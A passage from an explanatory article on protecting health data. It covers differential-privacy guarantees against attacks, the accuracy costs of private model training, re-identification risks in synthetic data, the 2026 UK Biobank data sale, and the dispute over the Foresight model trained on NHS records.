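where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *μ* is the most that one person can change the results, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For the Gaussian step-count release, *μ* is about 0.21. An attacker with a one in 1,000 chance of picking out Maria's record can improve it to at most about 0.2%. No attack, whatever its baseline, can gain more than about 8 percentage points, whereas converting the epsilon of 1 directly gives a limit of 46 points.

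Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the 2020 US Census, which used differential privacy with an epsilon of 10.6 for its state-level data. The usual way of converting epsilon into attack risk puts the maximum gain from an attribute inference attack at more than 99 percentage points. A more careful earlier method puts it at 73 points and theirs at 52, which is still considerable.

In their other census example, an attacker tries to infer whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and they report a gain of less than 0.001 points. By their definition, the baseline is the attacker's best guess without the release. Guessing "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could gain more than 0.01 points even if the Census Bureau had added no noise. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the release protects someone who has the disease. They do warn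 that organisations could make a release look safe by choosing a convenient baseline.

In practice, a developer aiming for a given level of risk can add about 20% less noise. In one test, GPT-2, a small language model, had to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. The developer allowed attackers to gain at most 15 points in reconstructing the training data. With that limit unchanged, accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than chance, to 70%. If the step-count study accepted the same 15 points, the noise in the last row of the table would fall from 115 steps to about 63, which is still a lot for an average of 97.

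In an interview with the synthetic-data project SYNTHIA, two of the researchers add that, in tests, epsilons as high as 100 often limit practical attacks well. As with the tests of C-AAE and CLOAK, a better attack may succeed where those tested failed. The proved limits also hold against better attacks, provided that the privacy unit is right. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers training language models on web pages often use one document as the privacy unit, because they can't find everything that mentions a given person. A wearable company has an account for each customer, so it has a much weaker excuse for not protecting all of a person's data together.

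### Training health models with noise

Averages can't train a model to detect falls or irregular heartbeats. For that, a developer can keep the raw recordings private and add the noise during training:

1. Pick a random batch of people, and calculate for each one how the model's weights should change to reduce its error on that person's data.
2. Shorten any change that exceeds a fixed length, so that nobody can influence the model too much.
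3. Add up the changes, add Gaussian noise and update the weights.

The method reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose the noise is five times the maximum length. If 500 people with ordinary heartbeats all need the same change, together they can push the model up to 500 lengths in that direction. Three people with a rare rhythm disorder can push it at most three lengths, which is less than the noise. The second step also tends to shrink their changes the most, because the model makes large errors on unusual people and would otherwise change a lot in response. Knolle and colleagues recommended differential privacy because membership inference works best on unusual patients, but predictions for those same patients stand to lose the most accuracy.

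*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) used differential privacy to train models that read chest X-rays and predict deaths from hospital time series. Accuracy fell steeply as privacy increased, and the largest demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions.

Later results on more data are better. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024). With an epsilon of 7.89, the average AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The loss was not generally larger for particular ages or sexes, but there were signs that it was larger for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups. An average loss of 0.03 is easy to accept for a screening tool, but it may understate the loss for patients with difficult diagnoses.

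Neither team used recordings from watches or beds. A model like BCG-FM is also harder to train privately because its training compares every sleeper with 4,095 others, so Maria's recording affects the changes calculated for everyone in the batch. Shortening the change calculated for her therefore doesn't limit her influence, and the developer would need a different privacy proof or training method.

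### Synthetic data

A hospital that doesn't want to share patients' records can train a generative model on them and share synthetic records instead. These should have realistic ages, illnesses and step counts. No row belongs to a real person, but it may still be possible to re-identify patients whose records were used for training.

A synthetic data generator is trained on real people's data and may have memorised some of it. Suppose only one wearer in a study is over 95, and she has a rare heart condition. If the synthetic file contains records like hers only when she is in the training data, those records reveal that she took part. Leaving them out would protect her, but then nobody could use the file to study the very old.

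Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) measured this risk in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. Their attacker has a target's record and trains many generators, some with the record and some without it. The attacker compares the generators' output to learn what the target's presence changes, then looks for those changes in the published file. In their tests, synthetic data either failed to prevent such attacks or lost its usefulness, and it offered no better compromise than traditional anonymisation. Some unusual people got little protection, and the publisher couldn't predict which people, because nobody knows in advance which patterns a generator will keep.

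Published code for two differentially private generators broke its privacy guarantee by taking the range of each column from the real data. If the oldest person in a study is 103, a synthetic file with a maximum age of 103 reveals that she took part, however much noise the generator adds elsewhere.

Publishers often use a simpler check. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, and compare it with the distance to the nearest real record that the generator never saw. If the training records are no closer, the file passes. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) showed in *The DCR Delusion* that files can pass this check and still be highly vulnerable to membership inference. A synthetic record may differ from Maria's in most columns but share the one combination of values that makes her unusual. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026)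 argues that generators of patient records need the kind of audit that language models get.

Training the generator with differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every record it produces. The protection comes entirely from the noise, which removes rare patterns as it does in any other model trained this way. Synthetic data is probably most useful for writing and testing software before a researcher gets access to the real records, since a program that reads step counts can be tested on invented ones.

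### Bringing the researcher to the data

A secure research environment leaves the records as they are and restricts what people can do with them. Approved researchers log in to the data holder's computers, run their analyses there and take away only the results. In the strictest version, someone checks each file before it is released. UK institutions describe the approach as the "Five Safes", meaning safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs.

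A controlled-access environment that blocks uploads makes a linkage attack harder because the attacker has to bring auxiliary data to the records. A researcher who can't upload a list of names can't match it to half a million patients, but they can still look for a neighbour whose operation and birth year they remember. The environment therefore protects people better against bulk attacks than against acquaintances.

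UK Biobank, a research charity, holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers, about 100,000 of whom wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. According to its own investigation (UK Biobank, 2026), from 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified data, and in 2021 it opened a cloud platform. In mid-2024 it made the platform compulsory for nearly all new projects and marked its files as non-downloadable.

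Researchers could still download their results, and no person or program checked them. A researcher could therefore download participants' records by altering them slightly and saving them as results.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. The investigation found three such listings:

- One offered health records for all 500,000 participants. A postgraduate who was not on the approved project at a Chinese hospital had logged in with a colleague's credentials and exported the data.
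- Another came from a temporary employee at a different hospital, who had also used a registered researcher's account.
- The source of the third is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing pointed to one hospital's project, but the file that the hospital got from the seller had come from another project.

UK Biobank could trace the data by matching the coded identifiers in a screenshot or file to the project that had received them. These pseudonyms helped to catch the people who misused the data but did not prevent the misuse.

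Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but its contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and the investigators relied heavily on accounts from the hospitals that they could not verify.

### How much harm did the leak do?

UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone re-identified a participant without the participant's cooperation, and puts the rate at under one in 500,000. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rate does not come from an attempt to identify all 500,000 people, and anyone who identified a participant for blackmail or gossip would have no reason to report it.

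The report also describes the data inconsistently. The covering letter says the data contain no indirectly identifying information, such as a rare occupation, but the investigators accept that a motivated person could identify somebody by combining the data with public information. They recommend new research because hard evidence on the risk is lacking.

Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports other leaks besides the sale. The Guardian found that researchers had exposed participants' data online on dozens of occasions. One file had millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. Someone who knows when a colleague was in hospital could search such a file for those dates. The platform's controls also don't cover files that researchers downloaded before 2024, so UK Biobank can only ask researchers to delete them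 and audit some of the answers.

UK Biobank closed the platform after the sale came to light and said it would not reopen the platform until it could check outputs. Manual checks need a lot of staff, and the automated system is due in early 2027. Researchers around the world lost access, and UK Biobank covered the cost of storing their data and of the analyses it had interrupted.

Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported that UK Biobank also planned a strict limit on the size of exported files. That would stop anyone from taking the whole collection at once, but a file recording whether each of the 500,000 participants has a particular diagnosis takes up only about 63 kilobytes. Somebody therefore still has to check what each file contains.

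Nature's *A data leak shut a top research biobank* (September 2026) described the new safety measures and reported that protecting the data while keeping it available remained a challenge. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that oversight has to continue after a project gets access. The Biobank case supports this argument, since both of the exports that have been explained went through approved projects, and a stricter review of applications would not have revealed the borrowed passwords.

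### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight raised the separate questions of whether researchers had permission to train a model inside a secure environment and whether the model could ever leave it. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on health-service records from about 57 million people in England. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* explains that the model predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the team built it on Meta's language model Llama 2.

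Family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, a joint committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and another doctors' organisation said nobody had told it about their use in the AI project. RCGP (2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England, which runs the health service and the secure environment, to stop the processing and refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project, and its *Foresight AI case study* still listed it as paused in the summer of 2026.

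The campaign group medConfidential complained to the regulator about how the project was approved. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the project went through the internal process of Health Data Research UK, a research charity, and skipped the independent review that NHS England promises for GP data. The group relies partly on the fact that the project doesn't appear in published minutes, which isn't conclusive. Its stronger evidence is that when NHS England later sent the charity's other pending projects to its own advisers, in June 2025, the advisers declined to support most of them.

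According to the announcement, the team had "stripped away" personal information from the records. medConfidential replies that NHS England replaced names, addresses, birth dates and health-service numbers with a code but left everything else, including the dates on which a mother gave birth. It says that three or more such dates are almost certainly unique. A rough calculation supports this. If a first birth can fall on any day in 30 years and each later one on any of 1,500 days, three births have about 25 billion possible combinations of dates. Among two million mothers of three, the chance that another shares a given mother's dates would be about one in 12,000. A friend who remembers the three children's birthdays could therefore find the mother's whole medical history, but only with access to the environment.

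Nobody has alleged that anyone did this or that any Foresight data leaked, and the secure environment seems to have worked in that respect. medConfidential says that NHS England has refused requests to take the model out of the environment. The team published a paper about the model in August 2026, but according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it contains no results from the environment because the researchers had not asked for any output checks before the pause. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that an official Direction in 2026 authorised other uses of the Covid-era GP data. The Direction may settle part of the argument about permission for future projects, but not what to do with a trained model.

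A person can check a table of averages before it leaves the secure environment, but can't check several gigabytes of model weights. medConfidential wants researchers to test models inside the environment and export only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That is safe and useful for research, but if a prediction model has to stay inside, a doctor can't use it unless the hospital sends in each patient's record. Researchers could release the model if they trained it with differential privacy, which sets a known limit on what it reveals about each person. With data from 57 million people, the added noise would reduce accuracy less than in a hospital study, although most of the loss would still be in predictions for patients with rare diseases.
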